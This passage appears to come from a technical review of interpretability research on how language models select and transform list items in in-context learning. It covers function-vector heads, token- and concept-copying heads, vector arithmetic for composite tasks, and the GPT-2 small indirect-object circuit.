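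The Pythia checkpoints also show when each kind of head develops. Induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that end up as function-vector heads have high induction scores early on, which fall as their function-vector scores rise. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction helps heads develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether these heads combine induction with something else, but the ablations count against this because function-vector heads with low induction scores also matter a great deal. To test the first explanation directly, researchers would have to remove induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still developed.

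An appendix sorts the 45 tasks into 32 transformation tasks and 13 selection tasks. It plots the effect of the ablations on each test task but gives no averages for the two kinds. By the paper's classification, only three of the 19 test tasks are selection tasks: naming the organisation in a sentence, picking the animal from a list of three words, and giving the first word of a list of five. The overall average therefore depends mostly on the transformation tasks. If ablating function-vector heads had no effect on the three selection tasks, the average drop would be only about 16% (3/19) smaller than if it affected them as much as the others. So the main result could hold even if selection didn't depend on these heads.

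*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compares tasks that require knowledge from training with tasks that require understanding the context. It studies models that replace some or all of their attention with a state-space mechanism, which carries a running summary of the text. The top function-vector heads were much the same across the knowledge tasks but varied more across the context tasks, and all but one of the models used different heads for the two groups. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja et al., 2025) uses another method, which attributes a model's output to individual heads, and also distinguishes heads that retrieve information from the prompt from heads that store knowledge about entities. If list tasks in ordinary transformers follow this pattern, a ranking of heads based on antonyms and capital cities will miss some of the heads that matter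 for selection.

### Copying tokens and copying whole words

After the model selects an item, a head still has to copy it to the final token. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found two sets of heads that copy in different ways. Token-copying heads are ordinary induction heads, which copy the next token whether or not it means anything. Concept-copying heads copy the meaning of a whole word, even one split into several tokens, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax" and "wing").

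To tell the two apart, the researchers wrote prompts in which a series of random tokens comes before a word such as "waxwing", and the same random tokens then appear again. At the last of the repeated tokens the model is ready to copy the word, and they saved each head's output at that point. They patched this output into a second prompt whose first half held different random tokens, so that it offered nothing to copy. Then they supplied "w" and measured how much the patch had raised the probability of "ax". A head that had copied only the next token would have helped with "w" but not with "ax". For a word $c$ with tokens $c_1, c_2, \dots$, and a series of random tokens $r_1, r_2, \dots$, the scores are

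$$\text{concept copying} = \operatorname*{mean}_{c}\big[P(c_2 \mid \text{patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{unpatched})\big]$$

$$\text{token copying} = \operatorname*{mean}_{r}\big[P(r_1 \mid \text{patched}) - P(r_1 \mid \text{unpatched})\big]$$

A head might raise the probability of $c_2$ simply because it copies several tokens at a time. To test this, the researchers measured the effect on $r_2$, the second of the random tokens. The largest effects on $r_2$ were at most a third as large as those for real words.

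When Llama 2 is about to copy "windowpane", the heads that score highest for token copying attend to the word's first token, and those that score highest for concept copying attend to its last token, where the model can combine information from the whole word. The two groups share few heads.

Feucht and colleagues ran the ablations on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a numbered list of ten words and a second numbered list that translated, altered or repeated them. The model had to supply the tenth entry of the second list. These are the results for Llama 2.

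| Second list | Concept-copying heads ablated | Token-copying heads ablated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translations, synonyms or antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little effect |
| The same words capitalised | Little effect | Little effect |
| The same English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| The same random tokens | Little effect | Accuracy collapses |

Either set of heads can copy English words, so the model can still copy them when one set is removed. Random tokens have no meaning to pass on, so only the token-copying heads can copy them. When the researchers ablated 32 of these heads, Llama 2 paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat. Llama 3, with token-copying heads also ablated, rewrote a Python loop as a shorter equivalent expression.

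The division is less clear in the other two models. In OLMo 2, ablating concept-copying heads also damaged the copying of random tokens. In Pythia, ablating token-copying heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but they note that the model was trained on far less text and may not have fully separated the two functions.

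A model could presumably copy "wheel" from "bread, stone, wheel" by either route, as it does for English words in the ablation test. If the items were random strings, it would need token copying. With single-token words, the separation between the routes was weaker in Llama 2 as well.

Neither route alone explains how the model picks "wheel". Suppose the prompt has five solved examples, each with an arrow before the answer. At the final arrow, an ordinary induction head would find an earlier arrow and copy the answer that followed it, such as "coat" or "lamp". To get the task right, the model needs something to direct a copying head to the last word of the new list.

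Function-vector heads carry information about the transformation, and in translation they do a different job from concept-copying heads. Feucht and colleagues patched the outputs of concept-copying heads from a prompt where Llama 2 was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian into a prompt that translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model gave the Chinese word for "child". When they instead patched the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian. So the concept-copying heads determined which word to output, and the function-vector heads determined the language.

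This didn't work for every pair of languages. Patching function-vector heads from Spanish–Italian into Japanese–Chinese didn't make the model answer in Italian. The two groups of heads also overlap. In each of the two Llama models, one head scores highest both as a concept-copying head and as a function-vector head.

Ablating function-vector heads also caused a large drop in performance on the list tasks that the model can't solve by copying tokens. The model can repeat a list word for word by continuing the pattern, and it seems to have little need for these heads when it does. It may depend on them more when it has to give the last word of a new list, because there is no pattern to continue.

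### Finding an item without a matching cue

These ablations show that transformation relies much more than selection on the upper feed-forward layers, and that different heads can carry the information about which word to output and the information about what to do with it. They don't show how a model finds an item by its ordinal position, because most of the tasks provide another way to find it. The coloured-object question names the object, and the capital-city question names the country. In both vocabulary lists, the number 10 comes before the answer, so a head could find the right entry by matching the number.

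A model that repeats a whole list doesn't need the numbers, because it can look up the word it has just written and write the next one. In one sample, Llama 3 with 32 token-copying heads ablated repeated all ten words in the right order but left out the numbers. So the numbers weren't essential in that case, but the model could still have relied on the order of neighbouring words. When the task is to give the last word of "Bread, stone, wheel", the model has neither numbers nor a word it has just written to guide it.

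Only one of Yin and Steinhardt's test tasks involves selecting by position. The task is to pick the first of five words, which a model can do by copying the start of the list by default. A better test would compare tasks that use the same lists. If an ablation left a model able to pick the fruit from "horse, plum, rabbit" but unable to pick the last word, the disabled heads would matter specifically for selecting by position.

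## Adding "take the last item" to "name the capital"

Todd and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the model has to pick an item from a list and transform it. In the Last-Capital task, the model is given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and must name the capital of the last country. Three other tasks use the same list.

| | Copy the country | Name its capital |
| --- | --- | --- |
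| First country | First-Copy: Italy | First-Capital: Rome |
| Last country | Last-Copy: France | Last-Capital: Paris |

They extracted function vectors for First-Copy, First-Capital and Last-Copy from prompts with examples, and combined them into a vector for Last-Capital:

$$v^*_{\text{Last-Capital}} = v_{\text{Last-Copy}} + v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}$$

The star marks a vector computed by this arithmetic rather than from examples of Last-Capital. The researchers added it in the usual way to prompts that had a list but no examples. If the composition works, the model answers "Paris".

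Adding Last-Copy to First-Capital would give a vector containing both positions ("last" and "first") and both operations ("copy" and "capital"). Subtracting First-Copy should remove "first" and "copy", leaving "last" and "capital".

### What has to add up

To see what this assumes, write the vector for position $x$ and operation $y$ as

$$v_{xy} = c + p_x + o_y + r_{xy}$$

Here $c$ is whatever all four vectors share, such as information about the prompt's format. The part $p_x$ depends only on where the item is, $o_y$ depends only on what to do with it, and $r_{xy}$ is a remainder that depends on the combination. Any four vectors can take this form, so nothing is assumed yet. Substituting it into the sum gives

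$$v^*_{\text{Last-Capital}} - v_{\text{Last-Capital}} = r_{\text{Last-Copy}} + r_{\text{First-Capital}} - r_{\text{First-Copy}} - r_{\text{Last-Capital}}$$

The composed vector is close to the extracted one only if the remainders are small or cancel out, meaning that the "where" and "what to do" parts are roughly additive.

Heads that carry only the position or only the operation contribute nothing to the remainder, but a head contributes if its output for "last" differs between copying and naming capitals.

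If the parts add up exactly, the composed vector and the extracted vector are identical and must have the same accuracy. A composed vector that does much better or much worse than the extracted one is therefore evidence against exact additivity.

### Results in three models

Todd and colleagues composed vectors for eight tasks that all use the last item of a list. The table shows four of these tasks. The "Ten examples" column gives the model's accuracy with ten examples in the prompt and no vector, and the other two columns give its accuracy with a vector and no examples.

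| Task | Model | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last-Country-Capital | GPT-J | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| | Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| | Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Last-Capitalize | GPT-J | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| | Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| | Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Last-Antonym | GPT-J | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
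| | Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| | Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Last-English-French | GPT-J | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| | Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| | Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

These figures cover every available query, including those the model gets wrong when given examples, so they aren't directly comparable with the main accuracies for single tasks.

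The largest model comes closest to additivity. On all eight tasks, its composed vector scores the same as the extracted one or higher, by at most 0.08. When the task is to give the past tense of the last verb, for example, the extracted vector scores 0.93 and the composed one 0.94.

The French result for this model is weak evidence, though, because both vectors mostly fail, and failing vectors have similar scores whether or not they are alike. The translation part may be the cause, since the ordinary English-to-French vector also has low accuracy in this model.

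In GPT-J, the composed vector does better on seven of the eight tasks. The most striking result is for capitals, where it scores four times as high as the extracted vector and nearly twice as high as the model with ten examples. Exact additivity can't explain this. GPT-J gets Last-Capital right only 32% of the time, so it may represent the combined task poorly but its parts well. Or the composed vector may be longer and so have a stronger effect. Davidson and colleagues found that adding the same vector twice can raise accuracy, but Todd and colleagues don't report the lengths of their vectors.

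The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 shows the opposite pattern on capitals. The model does well when given examples, and the extracted vector preserves most of that accuracy, but the composed vector is only half as accurate. The composed vector also does worse on antonyms and French. These three tasks require the model to produce a different word, whereas capitalising only changes the word's form. However, naming the company that makes a product also requires a different word, and on that task the composed vector scores 0.60 and the extracted one 0.44.

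### Selecting and transforming as separate mechanisms

Todd and colleagues suggest that composition may depend on selection and transformation being different components of a language task. The composed vector would then trigger two mechanisms, one that finds and extracts the item and another that transforms it.

The best support comes from the largest model. All eight compositions take their position part from copying tasks:

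$$v_{\text{Last-Copy}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}} \approx p_{\text{last}} - p_{\text{first}}$$

Adding this difference to a vector for "capital of the first country" or "past tense of the first verb" shifts the task to the last item. Since the difference was taken from copying, its transfer suggests that the model represents "last" in much the same way for each operation. This also fits the ablations by Merullo and colleagues, in which removing upper feed-forward layers harmed transformation much more than selection.

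The smaller models make the case for separate mechanisms less convincing. If the 13-billion-parameter model had independent mechanisms for selection and transformation, the same change of position should work with any operation the model can perform. It works with capitalising but much less well with naming capitals, although the extracted Last-Capital vector shows that the heads can convey that task. "Last" and "capital" may interact in this model, or its First-Capital vector may be poor. Todd and colleagues don't report how well each of the three component vectors works on its own task, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

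The wrong answers would also help, because they would distinguish failures that an accuracy score groups together as errors. For the example list, "Rome" would mean that the change of position had failed, and "France" would mean that the transformation had failed. "Moscow" would suggest a correct transformation of the wrong item.

Testing only the last item is also a problem because that item is closest to the final token. A model steered towards capitals might name the capital of the nearest country by default, so the composition could succeed by removing "first" without adding a usable representation of "last". A better test would also compose vectors for the middle item, or reverse the arithmetic to build First-Capital from Last-Capital. It would also measure how often the ordinary capital vector gives "Paris" on these lists.

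### Later attempts to add vectors

Later studies of vector addition combine one transformation with another. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, tested three such combinations in GPT-J, including antonyms with English to French. For each task, they averaged the whole residual stream at the final token, then took the mean of the two tasks' averages. They also tested conceptors, which are matrices that rescale the directions in the residual stream according to how strongly a task's activations use them. Combining two conceptors with a logical AND worked better than taking the mean of two vectors.

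This is only weak evidence against additivity, because the mean halves each task's specific part but keeps the shared part $c$ at full strength. The shared part can reduce accuracy. When Postmus and Abreu subtracted an average over general text from the vector for capitals alone, its best accuracy rose from 32.0% to 63.9%. Todd and colleagues' equation avoids the imbalance because it adds $c$ twice and subtracts it once.

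In *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained vectors instead of extracting them. For each task, they used ten input-answer pairs to optimise a vector added at layer 4 of Llama 3 8B. They then added the vectors for two tasks together and compared the sum with a vector trained on the combined task. The table gives the proportion of exact matches.

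| Combined task | Sum of two vectors | Vector trained on the combined task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French antonym | 0.324 | 0.551 |
| German antonym | 0.237 | 0.546 |
| French synonym | 0.644 | 0.768 |
| German synonym | 0.601 | 0.780 |

The antonym results are the more informative ones. By itself, the antonym vector scores 0.514 and the French vector 0.795. If errors in the two steps were independent, their sum would score about

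$$0.514 \times 0.795 \approx 0.41$$

The actual figure of 0.324 is only slightly lower. The synonym results are probably weaker than they look. The synonym vector alone scores only 0.349, far below either synonym sum, and the sum for German synonyms scores about the same as the plain German vector, at 0.620. A word's translation is often also a translation of its synonym, so the translation vector may account for most of the score of each synonym sum.

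Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable later result in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*. They trained one vector to translate English into French and another to turn masculine nouns into feminine ones, such as "actor" into "actress". With the sum of the two, a model performed the combined task, such as turning "actor" into "actrice", much more accurately than it did with eight examples or with none.

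This result may not carry over to position. Yang and colleagues found that tasks with the same possible answers have similar vectors. Adding "French words" to "feminine words" might therefore work partly by favouring words that are both French and feminine. The last item of a list can be any word, so "last" has no such set of answers to favour.

*Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) works in the other direction, starting from a combined task. It averages the residual stream over prompts for that task and patches the average into prompts for each of its parts. The mean score over 15 combined tasks and four models was 0.66, where 1 means that the patch fully restores performance on the part. For some combined tasks, the patch restored performance strongly on one part but only weakly on the other. So a vector for a combined task often contains usable information about its parts, but this doesn't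 establish that it is simply the sum of the vectors for those parts.

Putting separate tasks in the same prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will combine them either. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gave models examples of two simple tasks and of the two combined. The models sometimes performed only one of the simple tasks, and did so more often when the prompt included more examples of it.

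Additivity holds much more closely for the examples within a prompt. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted a separate vector for each example by preventing the final token from attending to the others. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the function vector of the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. The sum also preserved most of the function vector's effect on prompts without examples.

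However, these examples all demonstrate the same task. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, so it isn't very surprising that contributions from different examples add up. The attention formula doesn't make "last" and "capital" additive in the same way, because each Last-Capital example demonstrates both at once.

Results are also mixed in a diffusion model that solves grid puzzles. *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning* (2026) found that vectors for moving and recolouring cells compose accurately from the same starting grid, but the effect of adding a cell depends strongly on the cells already there.

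### Where the position part could act

Even if the position part combined perfectly with every transformation, this wouldn't show that it works through attention. Suppose that adding $p_{\text{last}}$ at the final token makes the model use the last country. Leaving aside normalisation, the vector directly changes the final token's query and value in a later attention head, and also the input to a later feed-forward layer's non-linear function:

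$$\Delta q = p_{\text{last}} W_Q, \qquad \Delta v = p_{\text{last}} W_V, \qquad \Delta u = p_{\text{last}} W_{\text{in}}$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_V$ produce the head's queries and values, and $W_{\text{in}}$ is the first matrix of the feed-forward layer. All three changes are linear in the added vector, so additivity fits each equally well. Only the query change can directly move attention from "Italy" to "France". As with the vectors for single list tasks, a feed-forward layer could instead select from words already copied to the final token.

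The experiment also doesn't show whether the model picks the country before it finds the capital. Picking the last country and then naming its capital gives "Paris", but so does working out every country's capital and then picking the last one. The composed vector is consistent with both procedures because it is a sum, and the order of terms in a sum makes no difference. The residual stream at "France" could already contain information about Paris before any head copies from it.

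Yang and colleagues provide evidence that task vectors can act through values. If $\theta$ is the vector added at the final token $N$, and $\alpha_{NN}$ is the weight with which a later head attends from that token to itself, then the head's output gains the term

$$\alpha_{NN}\, \theta\, W_V W_O$$

This term doesn't require the head to attend anywhere new. To test its importance, Yang and colleagues added up $\theta W_V W_O$ over all later heads, rescaled the sum to the length of $\theta$, and injected it in place of the original vector. They also added $\theta$ itself at the last layer, which contributed little. This reconstruction restored much of the gain in accuracy, and a similar one from feed-forward layers restored much less.

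The test used three word transformations and four classification tasks, none of which involves picking an item by its position in a list. Even for those tasks, it doesn't rule out changes in attention, because later heads also compute their queries from a stream that contains the injected sum. For Last-Capital, a more direct test would record where the later heads attend with and without the position part, then patch only their queries to see whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

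## How an added vector could redirect attention within a list

A function vector could change the queries of later attention heads so that they attend to the last word of a list instead of the first, and copy that word. GPT-2 small uses a similar mechanism to choose between two names in a sentence, though it doesn't learn that task from examples in the prompt.

### From an added vector to a change in attention

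Suppose researchers add a vector $v$ to the residual stream $\mathbf h$ at the final token. Leaving aside some complications, a later head then computes its query from $\mathbf h + v$:

$$q' = (\mathbf h + v)\,W_Q = q + vW_Q$$

If $k_i$ is the key of list item $i$, the item's match score changes by

$$\Delta s_i = \frac{(vW_Q)\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

After the softmax, the ratio between the attention weights of items $i$ and $j$ becomes

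$$\frac{\alpha'_i}{\alpha'_j} = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j}\; e^{\,\Delta s_i - \Delta s_j}$$

For example, if a head attends only to a list of five items and their scores are equal, each item gets 20% of the attention. If the vector raises the last item's score by 3 and leaves the other scores alone, the last item's weight becomes

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + 4} \approx 0.83$$

and the other four get about 4% each. The head now copies mostly from the last item, although the vector contains no information about which word is there.

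If the vector raised all five scores by 3, each item would still get 20%. The vector can redirect attention within the list only if the items' keys have different dot products with $vW_Q$. Selecting by position therefore requires keys that depend on the items' order. Relatedly, *DISCO* (2025) proves that adding the same vector to every key leaves a head's attention unchanged, whereas adding a vector to the query changes the ratios of attention between tokens.

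Few heads attend only to a list. Yang and colleagues found that randomly chosen heads give most of their attention to the first token of the prompt. If that token gets 90% of a head's attention and five list items get 2% each, adding 3 to the last item's attention score raises its share to only 29%. The heads that mattered most for Yang and colleagues' trained task vectors gave less attention to the first token and more to the end of the prompt, so a vector might redirect them more easily.

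The derivation also leaves out normalisation. Models rescale the residual stream before a head computes its query, so adding a large $v$ shrinks the original part of the query and weakens its effect on attention. If $v$ is as long as $\mathbf h$ and at right angles to it, their sum is $\sqrt 2$ times as long as $\mathbf h$, and rescaling reduces the original part of the query to about 71% of its former size.

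In models with rotary position encoding, such as GPT-J and Llama 2, a fixed $vW_Q$ could favor tokens at a certain distance from the final token, even if all the keys were the same before rotation. This might be enough for "last word", which is always near the end of the prompt. It would work less well for "first word", because the distance to the first word grows with the length of the list.

Finally, several layers usually separate the vector from the head. A vector added at layer 9 changes the outputs of the next few layers, and a head in layer 15 receives those changes along with the vector itself. The total change in the query may therefore be very different from $vW_Q$.

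Yang and colleagues found that, when the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the later layers act almost linearly on an injected vector. They modelled the resulting change in the final layer as the same for every review. Vectors for list position can't work this way because, as the earlier example showed, fixed boosts to words can't select the first word of both "bread, stone, wheel" and its reverse. At some point the vector's effect has to depend on the list, as it would if the vector changed where an attention head attends.

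### What causal masking rules out

In the tests without examples, researchers add the function vector at the final token, after the model has read the whole list. Causal masking prevents earlier tokens from drawing on later ones, so the residual streams, keys and values at "bread", "stone" and "wheel" are identical in every layer with or without the vector. The vector can therefore affect the answer only by changing what the final token reads from the list, or what the model does with the information at the final token.

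Within a later head, the added vector can shift attention from one list item to another only by changing the final token's query. The vector also changes that token's key. Because the token attends to itself, this affects the weights of the list items, but it scales them all by the same factor.

This argument doesn't apply to prompts with examples, because the model processes the examples before the new list, so the items' own representations could reflect the task. It also doesn't apply when researchers add a vector at every token.

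### Three possible explanations

A function vector for "last word" might change the queries of later attention heads so that they attend to the last word and copy it. Alternatively, heads might copy all the words to the final token whatever the task, along with some information about their order. The vector would then influence which word the later feed-forward layers select. Or the vector might only make the model more likely to copy something from the list, with the model's default tendency determining which word.

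Added vectors don't always work by redirecting attention. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found that freezing all attention scores lowered the performance of an added vector by only 8.83%. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that a vector trained to improve reasoning worked equally well when added after the attention step instead of before it. Yang and colleagues' evidence that task vectors act through values also supports this view. However, none of these studies required a model to pick an item by its place in a list. A vector that promotes a general kind of answer may work without any new information from earlier tokens.

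One experiment could distinguish all three explanations. Researchers would run a model on a list with the vector for "last word" and save the attention weights of all later heads. They would then replace the vector with the one for "first word", and run the model once normally and once with the attention weights fixed at the saved values. These are the predictions:

| How the vector works | "First" vector, normal attention | "First" vector, attention fixed |
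| --- | --- | --- |
| It changes the queries of later heads | First word | Last word |
| It affects the choice among words already copied | First word | First word |
| It strengthens a default habit of copying | Same word as before | Same word as before |

The table assumes that the "last word" vector gives the right answer. If default copying is responsible, the vector gives the right answer only because the model tends to copy the last word anyway. The results could also be mixed. For example, the effect could depend mostly on queries in one model and mostly on feed-forward layers in another.

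### Choosing between two names in GPT-2 small

Position steers attention through queries in at least one well-studied case. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model can find it by choosing the name that occurs only once.

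They measured performance mainly by the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before the final softmax. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model, probably because it compares the right name with all other tokens, not just the wrong name.

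Wang and colleagues traced the computation backwards from the output. In the order in which the model carries it out, the main steps are:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and others to the token after it. Their outputs contain information about where the first "John" is.
2. At the final token, four heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "John" and copy this information. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John".
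3. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, called name movers, read the information through their queries. They attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The combined output $o$ of the S-inhibition heads changes a name mover's query by about $oW_Q$. The formula is the same for an added vector, except that here the model produces $o$ itself.

To test the link, Wang and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces a head's output only where a chosen later component reads it. They saved the S-inhibition heads' outputs from sentences with three different names, then fed them into the name movers' queries while the model ran on the original sentence. The name movers shifted their attention from "Mary" towards the first "John", and the logit difference fell. This is direct evidence that the S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' queries.

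The name movers copy whichever name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues applied a name mover's value and output matrices to the representation of a name, that name was among the five most likely tokens more than 95% of the time. For an average head, this happened less than 20% of the time.

### Separating position from identity

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from "John" by signaling which name to avoid or which position to avoid, whatever name is there. Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal.

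In the original sentence, both signals lead to the first "John". The researchers therefore wrote other sentences in which one or both signals changed, saved the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads, and patched them into the run on the original sentence. The table gives an example of each kind of sentence and the average logit difference after patching. A positive number means the model still gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John".

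| Source of the patched outputs | Name to avoid | Place to avoid | Logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary and John … John gave | John | Second | 3.55 |
| Anna and Paul … Paul gave | Unrelated | Second | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | Mary | Second | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John gave | John | First | −0.99 |
| Paul and Anna … Paul gave | Unrelated | First | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary gave | Mary | First | −3.16 |

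Reversing only the token signal lowers the logit difference to 1.77, but the right name still has the higher logit. Reversing only the position signal gives "John" the higher logit. Reversing both signals makes the name movers attend to the first "John" and copy it.

Wang and colleagues summarise the results with a linear formula:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

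Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the reversed signal. In this formula, the position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal. The formula's average error is 7% of the original logit difference. All six measured values are above its predictions, by 0.28 on average, so there may be a small preference for "Mary" that comes from neither signal.

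The position signal comes from the heads that are active at the second "John". When Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Patching in outputs from sentences with different names in the same places had less than 8% of that effect. The S-inhibition heads presumably get the token signal directly from the second "John", since they attend to it.

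What kind of position the signal encodes is less clear. Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads from sentences with a longer opening, which moved both occurrences of "John" further along but kept the distance between them the same. The logit difference hardly changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, so the signal doesn't seem to depend on absolute position, such as "the fourth token". Wang and colleagues expect it to encode mainly the distance between the two occurrences, but a signal for ordinal position, such as "the second name", would also explain this result. Putting extra words between the two occurrences, without changing the order of the names, could distinguish the two.

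### How complete the explanation is

The full circuit has 26 attention heads, including several that play smaller roles. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. But the circuit leaves out some of what the model does. They found that removing certain groups of heads affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 in logit difference. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over their role.

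The role of the feed-forward layers is also unclear. The model could still do the task when the researchers removed any single one except the first, but it failed when they removed all of them after the first. Path patching shows that queries carry the position signal, but feed-forward layers may help to produce that signal or contribute to the answer in some other way.

Later work supports the importance of position. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) broke the heads' internal vectors into simpler features. The name movers' queries seemed to contain only position features. Their keys contained position features and combinations of position and name, while their values mostly contained names. This fits the idea that the name movers use position to find a name and the value to copy it, but it doesn't explain the smaller effect of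 the token signal. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also models the S-inhibition heads with the two signals and a linear formula, but it leaves out the sentences with unrelated names.

The model uses more than repetition to pick the right name. Wang and colleagues tested passages with an added sentence that repeats the right name. In their example, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day in the added sentence, and John then gives someone a bottle of milk. Both names now occur twice, but the model was still right in most cases. It ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that at least three of the four S-inhibition heads still attend mainly to the later "John" in these passages, which helps to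 explain why the model can still do the task. It remains unclear why these heads attend more to "John" than to the repeated "Mary".

### Pointing to an item with a fixed vector

The patched outputs in Wang and colleagues' experiments came from real sentences, so they could have contained information about much more than position. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) instead replaced the output of an S-inhibition head with a fixed vector taken from the model's weights. They split the matrix that produces the head's output into components, each of which writes to the residual stream along a single direction $u$. They then set the head's output to $au$ and varied the number $a$.

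The test used 200 sentences, with the correct name first in half of them and second in the rest. Moving $a$ in one direction made a name mover avoid the first name, and moving it in the other direction made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was correct. The vector contained no information about the sentence, so it acted only as a pointer to a position. A function vector for "last word" would have to do something similar.

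The effect on the model's answers was weaker than the effect on attention. When Merullo and colleagues patched these components between pairs of closely matched sentences, the logit difference fell by 97.5% on average, but the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases.

They also tested longer lists. A prompt lists some objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. The unaltered model has a strong bias towards the last object, which could make a "last word" vector look more effective than it is.

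With more than two objects, varying one component could move the name mover's attention only to the first or last object. Merullo and colleagues then varied three components together, testing 21 values of each, or 9,261 combinations. Combinations from different regions of this three-dimensional space moved the name mover's attention to different places in the list. As the list grew, the regions for the middle objects became narrower, and at around nine or ten objects they began to break up.

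Setting the three components to the region for the correct object raised accuracy from 64% to 86% on lists of three. On lists of eight, it raised accuracy to about 51%, close to the unaltered model's accuracy on lists of four. The researchers chose the region using the known position of the right answer, so the experiment shows that fixed vectors can point to items in a list, but not that the model can find the right vector by itself. Accuracy on the longer lists remained low, so this kind of pointer may not be precise enough to explain good performance on them.

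### Differences from a task learned from examples

GPT-2 small computes its position signal from the sentence it is completing, because that sentence shows which name occurs twice. In the list "bread, stone, wheel", nothing indicates that the last word is the answer. That information has to come from the examples, or from a function vector extracted from them.

A function vector could in principle hold a position signal. It consists of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and averaging keeps what the prompts have in common. In prompts for "last of three", the answer is a different word each time but always in the same place, so a position signal would survive the averaging while a token signal would mostly cancel out. However, the heads would have to produce a position signal, and Todd and colleagues chose them for their effect on transformation tasks, which gives no particular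 reason to expect one.

The S-inhibition heads also steer attention away from a name rather than towards one. That is enough to choose between two names, but to choose one of five items, a model would have to suppress the other four or use a signal that attracts attention to the fifth. The heads can suppress several items, since in the missing-object task they attend to all the repeated objects and suppress them. Merullo and colleagues found that on ordinary web text these heads are active mainly in lists and other places where the model should avoid repetition.

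It is also uncertain whether the mechanism carries over to other models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, Wang and colleagues found that some heads that directly affected the output didn't attend to either name. GPT-2 models start by adding a vector for each token's absolute position, so every key can reflect position. GPT-J and Llama 2 have no such vector, so the items' keys would have to reflect their order in some other way. Merullo and colleagues' method of tracing links between heads through the weights doesn't work for queries and keys in those models, because rotary encoding comes between the two.

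## How models keep track of an item's place in a list

A vector at the final token can direct attention to "the third item" only if something distinguishes that item from its neighbours. In a short list, three cues could do this: the item's ordinal position, its distance in tokens from the final token, and its closeness to a marker, such as the "Q:" before the list or the line break after it. These cues often point to the same word, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used.

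### Three cues to position

In Todd and colleagues' format, the list comes after "Q:" and is followed by a line break and "A:". The table compares two lists in this format. The words in the first list are single tokens, and those in the second are assumed to split into three tokens each, as "waxwing" does in Llama 2. The distances run from the final colon back to the end of each word, counting every comma, line break, letter and colon as one token.

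| | bread, stone, wheel | waxwing, marmalade, windowpane |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 7 tokens | 11 tokens |
| Middle word | 5 tokens | 7 tokens |
| Last word | 3 tokens | 3 tokens |

A head that always looked seven tokens back would attend to "bread" in one list and "marmalade" in the other. Only the last word is the same distance back in both lists, and it would be at that distance in a list of five words too.

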